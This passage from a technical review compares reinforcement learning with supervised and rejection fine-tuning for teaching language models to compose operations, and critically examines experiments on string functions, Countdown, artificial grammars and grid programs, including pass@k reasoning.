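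The weakness on right-heavy trees is much clearer in the smallest model than in the larger ones. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, right-heavy patterns score 8 points below left-heavy ones for subtraction and 16 points below for division. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gaps are 2 points and 1 point. In the largest model, right-heavy patterns score 2 points higher for subtraction and 3 points lower for division. A somewhat larger model therefore seems to mostly overcome the bottleneck, although Park and colleagues describe it as fundamental.

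The percentages also leave out puzzles where a model never tried the pattern. If a model wrote A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) only once and was right, it would score 100% on that pattern, even if it had missed a hundred other puzzles that needed it. A rarely used pattern could therefore be harder than the table suggests.

Park et al. conclude that structure matters more than length, but their evidence for this ranking is weaker than their evidence that both matter. The share of puzzles solved falls by more than 20 points when a fifth number is added, but every five-number pattern is also new to the model, so a test of length in Countdown still includes some new composition.

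### Changing the shape of the data

He and colleagues tested a different kind of structural change, in which the operations stay the same but the data have an unfamiliar shape. In one task, the model builds a search tree by inserting numbers one at a time, with smaller numbers going to the left and larger ones to the right. Inserting 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives a balanced tree with three levels. Inserting the same numbers in ascending order gives a single line with seven levels, so the model has to compare the last number with six others before placing it.

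The researchers trained a model on trees from one distribution and tested it on trees that were more balanced or more skewed. They made a similar change in a task where the model links two numbers if they differ by more than a threshold, which was 30 in training and 10 or 50 in the new tests. If the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 49% of pairs are linked at a threshold of 30, 81% at 10, and 25% at 50.

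The trained model beat the base model in every setting, so its improvement didn't depend on the typical shape of the training data. The gain was largest on balanced trees and smaller on skewed ones, which He et al. attribute to the extra work of following a long branch. The gain was also smaller on graphs with few links, which is harder to explain that way because those graphs need less writing. The base model may have had less room to improve on them.

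These tests rule out a narrower explanation than Park et al.'s held-out patterns do. A skewed tree is unfamiliar, but the model still builds it through a chain of insertions, as it did in training. In Countdown, the arrangement of the operations is new.

He and colleagues came closer to testing the arrangement when they grouped mixed sequences by the number of switches between inserting and deleting. The model trained on single operations stayed close to the base model as the number of switches increased. Its training had covered both operations but never a switch from one to the other.

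## Comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training

A model that scores better on held-out compositions after RL may not have needed RL to improve. RL also gave it practice at composing operations, and it might have learned as much from the same problems through supervised training, which is often more stable and takes less compute.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both methods should start from the same model and train on the same problems and similar numbers of answers, though answers can be counted in more than one way. In the string-function study, one pass through the RL problems uses 800,000 answers, while supervised training on one solution per problem would use 50,000. Cheng and colleagues needed 180,000 mixed questions to reach high accuracy on familiar chains through supervised training, but used only 12,800 questions for RL. The actual gap is smaller, because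 RL samples several answers to each question and started from a model already trained on about 91,000 questions that taught the separate skills.

Even with equal numbers of answers, RL and supervised training can use different amounts of compute, because RL has to generate its answers as well as train on them. The source of the solutions, which can be a program, a stronger model or the model itself, also matters because some styles of solution may be much easier for a model to learn from than others.

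Tuning effort is the hardest thing to equalise, because researchers tend to work harder on the method they are proposing. Software errors can also bias the comparison. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes new training methods that seemed to beat the standard sequence of supervised training followed by RL. Some of the reported gains came from bugs in the training software, and the standard sequence did best once researchers fixed those bugs.

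"Supervised training" also covers two methods, SFT and RFT. SFT on written solutions shows the model how to combine operations, so comparing it with RL tests whether good examples can replace trial and error. RFT relies on the model's own answers and the same reward as RL, so comparing it with RL tests whether it matters how a method uses those answers and rewards. RL may outperform one of these methods but not the other.

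### The string functions again

Yuan and colleagues compared RL with several rounds of RFT, in which the model from each round produced the training answers for the next. Both methods started from the same model and used the same pairs of functions.

On held-out functions, RFT reached 15% accuracy at depth 2 and never passed 2.6% at depth 3, compared with 64% and 27% for RL. Later rounds of RFT improved little on the first. At depth 3, the RFT model still failed mostly by ignoring the composition or misreading how the functions were nested, much as the starting model did.

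The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the two runs differed in several ways.

| | Repeated RFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |
| Batch size | 128 solutions | 16 problems, with 16 rollouts each |
| New answers | After each round of training | Before each update |
| Wrong answers | Discarded | Made less likely |
| Problems left out | Always right or never right | Always right or never right |

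The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, was 20 times higher for RFT than for RL. That is a common choice for supervised training, but a lower rate might have worked better for training on the model's own answers. RL also samples new answers much more often. One pass through 50,000 problems in batches of 16 takes 3,125 updates, and RL samples new answers for each update. RFT works through a whole set of answers before it samples again, so by the end of a round the model is learning from answers that an older version of itself wrote.

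Yuan and colleagues list only one group of settings for each method. Their result is strong evidence that their version of RL beats their version of RFT, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from learning from failures. The test also doesn't show whether the RFT model failed to learn the pairs it practised or learned them but couldn't compose other functions.

### How failures could help

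Abdulsalam and colleagues offer an explanation for RL's advantage, based on how GRPO compares answers to the same problem. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, with a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G. Putting these into the formula for the advantage gives

A_success = √((G − n)/n)

A_failure = −√(n/(G − n))

Now take any feature that a rollout may contain, such as a particular shortcut. If k₊ successes and k₋ failures contain it, their advantages add up to

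k₊ × A_success + k₋ × A_failure = [k₊(G − n) − k₋n] / √(n(G − n))

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator. GRPO makes a feature more common if it occurs in a larger share of the successes than of the failures, and less common if the reverse is true. The calculation leaves out several details of GRPO, such as its limits on the size of an update, so it gives the direction of the change but not its exact size.

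Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. A useful shortcut occurs in all four successes and in three failures, where the model made a mistake elsewhere. An invalid shortcut occurs in two successes and nine failures.

| | Successes with it | Failures with it | Total push from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shortcut | 4 of 4 | 3 of 12 | (4 × 12 − 3 × 4)/√48 = +5.2 |
| Invalid shortcut | 2 of 4 | 9 of 12 | (2 × 12 − 9 × 4)/√48 = −1.7 |

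GRPO therefore encourages the useful shortcut and discourages the invalid one. RFT trains the model to copy the four correct answers in full, which include the useful shortcut four times and the invalid one twice, and does not use the nine failures.

Despite this copying, RFT can reduce the model's use of the invalid shortcut. The shortcut occurred in 11 of the 16 rollouts (69%) but in only half of the answers that RFT kept, so a model that learned to match those answers would use it less often than before. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT changes the model in the same direction as a basic form of RL that maximises the average reward.

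Failed rollouts matter because real training uses few samples and fairly large updates. If only one of four rollouts succeeds and it contains an invalid step, RFT trains the model to repeat that step. GRPO rewards the step too, but also penalizes it in any failed rollouts that contain it.

The formulas also point to a difference in how much the model learns from easy and hard problems under each method. In GRPO, the advantages of all the successes in a group add up to √(n(G − n)). For groups of 16, this is about 3.9 whether the model succeeds once, on a hard problem, or 15 times, on an easy one. RFT would keep one answer to the hard problem and 15 to the easy one. Unless researchers limit the number of answers kept per problem, RFT mostly trains the model on what it already does well.

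In the string-function study, some of the easy problems may have trained the model to skip functions, because two of the functions never change a lowercase word and skipping them still gives the correct answer. Suppose that in half of its answers, the starting model skipped one function of the pair, chosen at random. About 8% of those answers, or 4% of all answers, would still be correct. If 15% of all answers were correct, about a quarter of the solutions used for RFT would skip a function.

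Even so, a quarter is less than half, so RFT should have made skipping less common. Yuan and colleagues' classification of errors shows little sign of this on held-out functions, so the loss of information from failures doesn't seem to fully explain the result. The training settings may also have limited RFT, or the model may have learned to compose only the functions it practised.

### A closer match in the artificial grammar

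Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled their comparison more tightly. In their grammar, the model contracts a long word to a single letter. RFT and GRPO differed only in how they used the rollouts. Both used the same problems, batch size and optimizer (the procedure that updates the model), with four rollouts per problem and the same penalty for drifting from the starting model.

RFT improved faster at first, then levelled off. GRPO improved more slowly but kept improving and eventually overtook RFT, with the largest gap on the hardest problems. These results are averages over three runs. RFT's early lead fits the proof that training on correct answers alone can improve the model.

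The grammar can also be used to check whether RL did better simply because it tried more new steps. The RFT model tried many steps it had never seen in pretraining. Some were valid shortcuts, but a large share broke the grammar's rules, and this share stayed high throughout training. The GRPO model produced far fewer invalid steps and more valid shortcuts. The reward didn't depend on whether steps were valid, so GRPO could only have learned to avoid invalid steps because they led to the wrong letter more often.

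This is the best evidence that RL can beat RFT for reasons other than settings or the amount of exploration. It fits the proposed explanation well, but running GRPO without the penalty on failures would test that explanation more directly. If invalid steps then became as common as under RFT, the penalty would explain the difference. If they didn't, the difference might come from how GRPO weights easy and hard problems.

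### RL against worked solutions

He et al. compared RL with SFT on their data-structure tasks, using sequences that mix insertions and deletions. They wrote a solution template for each operation, and a program filled in the numbers. SFT on these solutions worked well on sequences as long as those in training, but accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, where RL held up better.

He and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly taught the model the pattern of the training problems rather than the general procedure, even though the solutions were correct at every step and had a regular form. But the solutions were written from templates, whose style may have been unfamiliar to the model, while RL let the model keep its own style. The comparison therefore changes both the training method and the source of the solutions.

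Kong and colleagues used the string functions to compare supervised training alone with supervised training followed by RL. When both stages used compositions of depth 3, RL raised accuracy on new compositions by an average of 40.3 percentage points across tested depths of up to 8. It raised accuracy on familiar compositions by much less. They found a similar pattern when they divided compositions of depths 2 and 3 between the two stages.

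| Compositions | Supervised training only | Followed by RL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, depth 2 | 91% | 99% |
| Familiar, depth 3 | 83% | 98% |
| New, depth 2 | 30% | 67% |
| New, depth 3 | 22% | 55% |

The gap between 83% and 22% shows that a model can learn to solve most of its training compositions without learning to combine the same functions in other ways.

Kong and colleagues think this happens because worked solutions always show a step in its usual surroundings. If sorting is always followed by reversing in training, a model can learn the two as a single routine without learning where one ends and the other begins. They express the general problem as a formula. Suppose that, for each problem, the training solutions come from a set that covers a share s of all the valid ways to solve it, weighted by how common each way is. Two descriptions of correct reasoning could then fit the training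 data equally well and still differ by

2 × (1 − average of s)

The distance between the distribution of training solutions and the distribution of all valid solutions is the sum of the absolute differences in the probability they give each solution, and it can't exceed 2. If the training solutions cover 60% of the valid ones, the distance is 0.8. RL can reduce it if the model sometimes produces the missing solutions.

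The RL model in this comparison also trained for longer and, in the experiment in the table, on more compositions. Kong and colleagues would have needed to continue supervised training on the RL problems to separate the effect of the method from that of the extra training. Their supervised data were sampled answers that had reached the right result, up to ten per problem, so the first stage was closer to RFT than to SFT on written solutions.

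### Breaking up steps that supervised training joined

If supervised training teaches several operations as a single routine, RL might separate them. *Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with arithmetic word problems. A problem might state that there are four times as many cats as hats, twice as many harps as cats, and so on through a long chain. The model has to find the last number, keeping only the remainder after division by 23 so the values stay small.

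Two models with 3 billion parameters underwent supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 384,000 solutions that always combined two operations in one step, such as 1 × 3 × 4 = 12. The training problems had 8, 16 or 24 operations, so no operation was ever left over. After SFT, the models could solve longer problems with an even number of operations, but their accuracy on problems with an odd number was close to chance (1 in 23). An odd number leaves one operation without a pair, and the training solutions never included a step with a single operation.

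Matsutani and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO on problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations, rewarding only the final answer. The models learned to solve problems with an odd number of operations, including much longer ones. Their answers became longer when the reward began to rise and shorter again later. The researchers suggest that the models first split the pairs of operations into single steps, then went back to pairs and used a single step only for the operation left over.

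The small number of possible answers probably helped RL get started. With eight rollouts per problem, a model that guesses at random has about a 30% chance of getting at least one right. Most early rewards would have gone to lucky guesses, but a model that occasionally handled the last operation correctly would have earned rewards much more consistently.

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that RL can break up the combined steps and SFT can't. However, only the RL training included odd problems. RFT on the same problems could also have found and kept answers that ended with a single step. The experiment does show that RL could learn to break up the steps from rewards on final answers, without any worked solution that demonstrated how.

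He and colleagues' models did poorly on sequences only a few times longer than those in training, but Matsutani and colleagues' SFT models could handle even-length chains several times longer than those they were trained on. SFT carried over to longer problems when solutions worked through the chain from start to finish or from finish to start, but not when they solved separate blocks and then combined the results. Poor results on longer problems may therefore be due to the solutions that researchers chose rather than to SFT in general.

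### Smaller gains on older tests

RL's advantage was much smaller in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026), which compared SFT with SFT followed by GRPO on established tests of composition. These included SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery, which requires translating questions about geography into database queries. The table shows percentage accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

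| Test | SFT | SFT followed by GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4 | 52.5 |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2 | 45.9 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 |

Most of the gains are between 2 and 3 points. The largest is on longer SCAN commands, but after GRPO the model still scored below the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni's best network reached in 2017 without any pretraining. Adding partial credit for the right elements and the right arrangement to the reward raised this score to 23.4%, but made little difference on most other tests.

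RL's advantage nearly disappeared when the models had ten attempts per problem. The SFT and GRPO models both solved about 23.8% of the longer SCAN problems and about 83% of those in the CFQ split that Fu and Liu examined. GRPO had mostly made correct answers easier to sample. Yue and colleagues found the same effect on mathematics benchmarks.

Fu and Liu also looked at three-token sequences in wrong answers. The SFT models' mistakes contained more of the sequences that were common in training, which suggests that these models were more likely to fall back on familiar patterns. RL weakened this tendency but didn't teach the models to solve many problems that they couldn't already solve in a few attempts.

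The design may have left RL little room to improve the model. RL started from a model that SFT had already taught to translate the training examples, so many groups of rollouts were probably all correct and gave GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. The models also wrote the output directly, without intermediate reasoning, whereas in the string-function study RL could change how the model worked through a problem before answering.

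### What better supervised data can do

Supervised training looks much stronger when researchers put more work into the data. In Ma and Anand's grid task, supervised training on 2.5 times as much data matched RL with eight times the rollouts. RL somewhat reduced the supervised data needed, but it didn't enable the model to compose more deeply. The supervised sets contained only hundreds of programs, so collecting 2.5 times as many could easily take fewer resources than running RL, provided there is a way to produce suitable solutions. Producing them is simple in a testbed where a program generates the problems from their answers.

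Supervised examples of composition may be necessary before RL can help. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied RL to problems with three to five parts. RL improved accuracy substantially if the earlier supervised data included two-part compositions, but not at all if the data contained only the separate skills. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The starting success rate may again explain the difference, since RL here started on problems with at least three parts instead of two.

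The form of the solutions also matters. A worked solution to a single function normally ends with the final answer, so it may teach a model to stop after one function, which was a common mistake in the string-function study. Yin and colleagues (2025) use solutions to single tasks in a format designed to be combined. According to He and colleagues, the aim is for supervised training on single tasks to transfer to compositions. If it does, some failures that seem to show a weakness of supervised training are due to training on solutions that weren't designed to be combined.

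Park and colleagues also found that, on four-number Countdown puzzles, models trained with SFT mastered right-heavy expressions first and balanced ones last, exactly the reverse of the order under RL. A structure that is hard to discover needn't be hard to learn from examples, because SFT shows the model working expressions that it would have to find for itself under RL. Adding reasoning to the supervised answers made the results worse, probably because the reasoning consisted of random attempts.

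### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known claim in this debate is the title of Chu and colleagues' 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. According to the summary in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a navigation task and a card game in which the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. SFT did well under the training rules but poorly when the rules changed, while RL adapted better. RL needed some SFT first, so that the model would follow instructions and keep to a stable answer format.

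*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card-game experiment and added Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. During training, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10. When a new prompt changed their value to 5, SFT models usually still treated them as 10.

The researchers tested whether the models had lost the ability to play by showing them the new rules but scoring their answers by the old ones. Most models did about as well as they had on the original game. They could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training. When the researchers varied the card values during training and stated them in each prompt, SFT models handled new values much better.

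Changing the value of a card doesn't test composition, but Lin and colleagues also tried harder problems, including puzzles with five cards. Models trained only on final answers did poorly on these. Training on worked reasoning helped considerably, and combining it with varied prompts matched or beat RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also points out that Chu and colleagues hadn't trained their SFT models on long worked reasoning. RL models can develop their own reasoning during training, so comparing them with models fine-tuned on short answers mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of reasoning.

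However, Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept the correct ones. Their result shows that SFT can pass on what an RL model has learned, but not that SFT could have produced it without RL.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the amount of data as well as its source. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. RL sampled eight answers per problem, while ordinary SFT used one correct answer. They then enlarged the supervised set to match what RL had used.

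| What they matched | Approximate supervised examples |
|---|---|
| Problems RL solved at least once | 10,000 |
| Correct rollouts | 39,000 |
| All rollouts, including wrong ones | 138,000 |

With 39,000 correct answers, SFT came close to RL on the other kinds of reasoning. With all 138,000 answers, it did about as well, although roughly 98,000 of them were wrong. This counts against the idea that RL does better because it discourages what occurs in failures, since here the model improved by copying failures. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain many correct steps. That is likely in a long mathematics solution with one mistake near the end, but less likely in a string problem where the model ignores a function.

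In the smaller sets, supervised training on answers from the RL-trained version of the same model led to better results outside mathematics than training on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B. In the full-sized sets, the best mixture took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and training on it beat RL. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, this supervised result depended on an earlier RL run.

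Some of the scores outside mathematics may reflect formatting more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose questions mostly have ten options, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%, while the model trained with SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. The SFT score is far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read. Part of RL's apparent advantage on this test may therefore come from keeping the expected format.

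A model may learn better from its own style of answer because of how SFT treats unlikely tokens. SFT increases the logarithm of each token's probability, p, and the slope of log p is 1/p. A token with a probability of 1% therefore gets a weight of 100, compared with about 1.1 for a token at 90%. Solutions from another source contain more of these unlikely tokens, and the model may spend much of its training learning their wording. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's loss by p, which cancels this weight. The change takes one line of code, and it improved on standard SFT in mathematics, programming and tasks with images. Some of the weakness that researchers attribute to supervised training may therefore come from its standard loss. Comparing RL with this version of SFT on held-out compositions would help show how much.

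## Testing whether RL produced an ability the starting model lacked

A model that does better after RL than after supervised training may still be doing something the starting model could already do occasionally. To check, researchers can give the starting model many more attempts than the trained model and see whether it catches up, or inspect the steps of the solutions to see whether the trained model solves problems in a new way.

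### What extra attempts can show

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, its true success rate could still be a little above zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate at about 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 1,024 failures, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, about 5% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success for RL to reinforce.

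Giving the starting model more attempts can't prove that it lacked an ability. It can only show that the ability was out of reach within a practical number of attempts, and the result depends on what number counts as practical. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a set of problems from 0.01% to 1%. The starting model succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts, so a test with 100 attempts would probably miss the ability, while a test with 100,000 would probably detect it.

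| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 1 point |
| 1,024 | 10% | almost 100% | 90 points |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 100% | almost none |

As the number of attempts increases, the gap between the starting model and the RL-trained model widens and then closes, even though each model's success rate per attempt stays the same. If the gap is still widening at 1,024 attempts, the starting model rarely succeeds, but more attempts might close the gap.

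Guessing makes the test less reliable when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) examined a set of probability problems from OMEGA whose test answers take only 30 different values. The base model solved all of them when given 8,192 attempts per problem, but a program that picked one of the 30 values at random would solve 99% of them within 128 attempts. Guessing is much less of a concern for the string functions, because there are so many possible strings.

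Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure that takes reliability into account. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

Pass@1 weights every value of τ equally. Pass@1,024 puts 99% of its weight on values below about 0.45%, so it hardly distinguishes a model that solves a problem 1% of the time from one that always solves it. On OMEGA's harder tests, GRPO raised the share of problems that the model solved at least 80% of the time from 1% to 12%. That is a useful gain in reliability, but Cover@τ can't show whether the ability is new, because a model that goes from 5% to 80% on a problem scores much better at high values of τ even if RL only reweighted its existing solutions.

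A model can also go from no observed successes to frequent ones just by getting better at each step. If it gets each of five steps right 30% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes all five 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it completes them 17% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested whether RL produced a new ability using four artificial algebraic systems. In one, each element is a setting of three rotors, and the model combines two settings by adding their letters, with A as 0, Z as 25, and sums wrapping around after Z. Combining A,B,C with B,B,Z gives B,C,B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Of the problems that the starting models failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Their average success rate on the problems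 they solved was about 60%.

Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because the models now solve problems they previously seemed unable to solve. But solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts is a low bar. A model with a true success rate of 0.24% on a problem has about a 27% chance of doing so, and at 2.3%, the highest rate the researchers treat as effectively zero, the chance is 95%.

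Their result also seems to conflict with the string-function study, where RL on single functions barely helped with compositions. The models in the two studies may have failed for different reasons. In the string-function study, the starting model mostly ignored or misread the composition, so better accuracy on single functions couldn't help much. Wang and colleagues' models may already have been able to work through a long expression and failed because they made mistakes along the way.

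### What the steps can show

Inspecting the steps can separate these two cases. It can also show that a large gain came from choosing between procedures the model already knew, as in *Select and Improve*. The problems in that study use arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, written as unfamiliar symbols. The model must find either the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number or the starting number that leads to a given result.

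One model had learned from supervised training to reason forwards from the start and backwards from the result, but it chose between the two at random. RL taught it to match the procedure to the problem, and its accuracy on problems with six to nine steps rose from 47% to 96%. A model that had learned only forward reasoning barely improved with RL, from 57% to 58%. A researcher who saw only the first model's scores might have concluded that RL had taught it a new way to solve the problems.

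Inspection also has limits, because when a model explains its reasoning in ordinary prose, a person or another model has to judge which procedure it used. The starting model might have used the same procedure in a few answers, so researchers need to check its answers too. A convincing case for a new ability therefore needs both tests.

### Deeper string compositions

Yuan and colleagues applied both tests to the string functions. They tested the starting model, the model trained with RL on single functions, and the model trained with RL on both single functions and pairs. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

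At depths 1 and 2, the starting model gradually caught up with the model trained by RL on pairs of functions as both were given more attempts, as in the benchmark results of Yue and colleagues. On deeper problems the gap widened, and at depth 5 it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. RL on single functions alone produced nearly the same curves as no RL at almost every depth.

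Yuan and colleagues take the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill, but RL could have produced both patterns by raising success rates in the same way at every depth. The gap would then close quickly at depth 2, where the starting model often succeeds, and still be widening at depth 5, where it hardly ever does. The widening gap does show how a benchmark with problems of mixed difficulty can hide progress on the hardest ones.

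The depth-5 result also suggests the new skill is uneven. A model that solved every depth-5 problem 4% of the time would solve nearly all of them within 1,024 attempts. Since Yuan and colleagues describe the starting model's pass@k on the hard problems as near zero, a gap of only 25 points means the trained model still failed most of the problems on every attempt. It may have succeeded mainly on problems whose strings stayed short or whose functions were easy to apply.

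The failure analysis is better evidence that RL changed how the model works. After RL on pairs of functions, the model stopped ignoring the composition, and errors in single functions became its main failure. Better accuracy on single functions couldn't have caused that change.

An answer counts as a single-function error only if it follows the composition correctly. If it gets a function wrong and also misreads the composition, it goes into another category. Many of the model's earlier mistakes on single functions would therefore have been counted in other categories, so the rise in single-function errors doesn't mean that the model became worse at single functions.

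In one published example, the problem is func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))), which removes the vowels, doubles each remaining letter and then alternates between lower and upper case to give "hHtTkK". A model trained only by rejection fine-tuning applied one function and gave "hToEk". Yuan and colleagues mark this as stopping too early, but the model also incorrectly recalled func_14 as the function that alternates case. The model trained with RL on single functions left out the doubling and gave "hTk". The model trained on pairs eventually got the right answer.

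The analysis puts all correct answers into one category, whatever their reasoning, and would be stronger if it examined how the starting model reached its few correct answers. If the starting model worked through the nesting properly in those answers, RL made an existing procedure much more common. If it mostly got them right by luck or on problems where it could safely skip a function, the case that RL produced a new procedure would be stronger.

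### Shortcuts under a token limit

Abdulsalam and colleagues used a program to check every step exactly against their artificial grammar, and they knew everything the network had seen in pretraining. They defined difficulty by how far a solution that applies one rule at a time exceeds the limit of 256 tokens per answer. Such a solution fits within the limit at difficulty 1, is one step too long at difficulty 2, two steps too long at difficulty 3, and so on.

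The table shows how many problems the pretrained network solved at least once. Each level has 16 problems.

| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After RL on problems of difficulty 1 to 3 only, the network solved problems of difficulty 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The pretrained network had failed to solve them in 1,024 attempts.

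The sample is small, with 32 problems across the two hardest levels. By the rule of three, the pretrained network might still solve up to about 9% of such problems in 1,024 attempts. Even if it did, RL could have greatly expanded what the network could do in practice.

The token limit matters because it rules out the network's usual procedure. Suppose the limit leaves room for three steps and the network has to contract bbimrgdg to b. Applying one rule at a time takes four:

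1. Contract imr to q, which gives bbqgdg.
2. Contract gd to j, which gives bbqjg.
3. Contract bb to s, which gives sqjg.
4. Contract sqjg to b.

A macro contraction can replace the last two steps by rewriting bbqjg directly as b. Those steps have to happen in order, because the string sqjg doesn't exist until bb has become s. A parallel contraction can replace the first three steps by rewriting bbimrgdg directly as sqjg, because those steps change separate parts of the word. Either shortcut brings the solution within the limit.

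Pretraining included no shortcuts of either kind, and they took a long time to appear in RL. In its early successes, the network mostly applied one rule at a time. Macro contractions began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule contractions by around iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later. The network found new macro contractions fastest around iteration 10,000, but it also increasingly reused old ones. By the end of training, most of the macro contractions it used had appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it wasn't just finding them by chance.

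This is stronger evidence of a new procedure than the string-function study, since the researchers know what pretraining contained and can check each shortcut. But the new ability is partly that of giving shorter answers. The pretrained network might have solved some of the harder problems one rule at a time if it had been allowed more tokens. A test with a higher token limit would show how much of the gap comes from the limit.

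The pretrained network failed six of the 16 problems at difficulty 1 in all 1,024 attempts, even though a full solution to each would have fit within the length limit. RL therefore also had to make the network's ordinary contractions more reliable. Problems at difficulty 1 made up 60% of the RL training set and let the network earn rewards before it had any shortcuts.

During RL, the network sampled each token from only the five most likely options. If the researchers used the same setting for the 1,024 attempts, no number of attempts could have produced a solution that needed a less likely token. RL could still have made such a solution possible by moving the necessary tokens into the top five as the network trained on easier problems.

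The reward didn't depend on whether the steps were valid, so a few of the trained network's successes could contain invalid steps, although the audit found relatively few such cases after RL.

### When supervised examples set the limit

Ma and Anand reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the grid task, where the model sees grids before and after a transformation and has to write the program that performs it. They argue that supervised training determines whether a model can compose the operations, and that RL keeps this ability without extending it. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B, and they repeated some with the 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions and with Llama-3.1-8B.

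The base model solved none of the test problems, so any later success came from fine-tuning. The test has 500 problems at each depth. The score is pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 programs works on every grid not shown in the prompt.

The first experiment varied the depth-2 supervised examples. Some used irreducible programs, and others used programs that a single operation could replace. The researchers also varied whether they chose the example grids adversarially, to rule out simpler explanations. The table shows the scores on new depth-2 problems.

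| Training programs | Adversarially chosen grids | Ordinary grids |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The reducible examples taught the model almost nothing about composition. If a program flips a grid twice but a half turn explains the same change, the model doesn't need to combine two operations. Increasing the number of single-operation examples from 550 to 1,000 or using random depth-2 programs didn't help much either, and scores were between 0% and 2.2%.

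Ma and Anand conclude that composition requires both irreducible programs and adversarially chosen grids. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, because irreducible programs with ordinary grids still scored 6.9%, far above either result for reducible programs. The choice of program mattered most, and adversarially chosen grids increased the score by a factor of about 2.7.

Adding more irreducible examples also raised the score steadily, from 0% with none to 33.6% with 250. The model's successes covered 139 of 427 pairs of operations, so it hadn't just memorised a few common pairs.

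In another experiment, the researchers replaced some irreducible examples with reducible ones, keeping the total at 100. The first column shows the share of examples that a shallower program could account for.

| Examples with a shortcut | Examples without one | Score at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84 | 14.7% |
| 30% | 70 | 13.4% |
| 54% | 46 | 10.6% |
| 77% | 23 | 3.6% |

Ma and Anand say that the shortcuts actively destroy the ability to compose. But each added shortcut also removed a useful, irreducible example, and that loss alone could explain much of the decline. If the score rose linearly from 0% with no irreducible examples to 33.6% with 250, a model with 23 would score about 3%, close to the 3.6% in the table. To show that shortcuts do harm, the researchers would need to add them while keeping the number of irreducible examples fixed.

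The last supervised experiment added examples of depth 3. It produced these scores at each depth.

| Test problems | No depth-3 examples | 250 depth-3 examples | 500 depth-3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 20.4% | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Depth 3 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| Depth 4 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Training on depth 3 helped at depth 3 and also at depth 2, probably because a program with three operations contains shorter pieces that the model can reuse. It helped little at depth 4. The difference between 3.0% and 2.4% is only three problems out of 500, so it is probably noise. The scores of 1.0% and 1.4% without depth-3 examples may not reflect any skill at those depths, because up to 1.5% of the problems could contain a shortcut that the filters missed.

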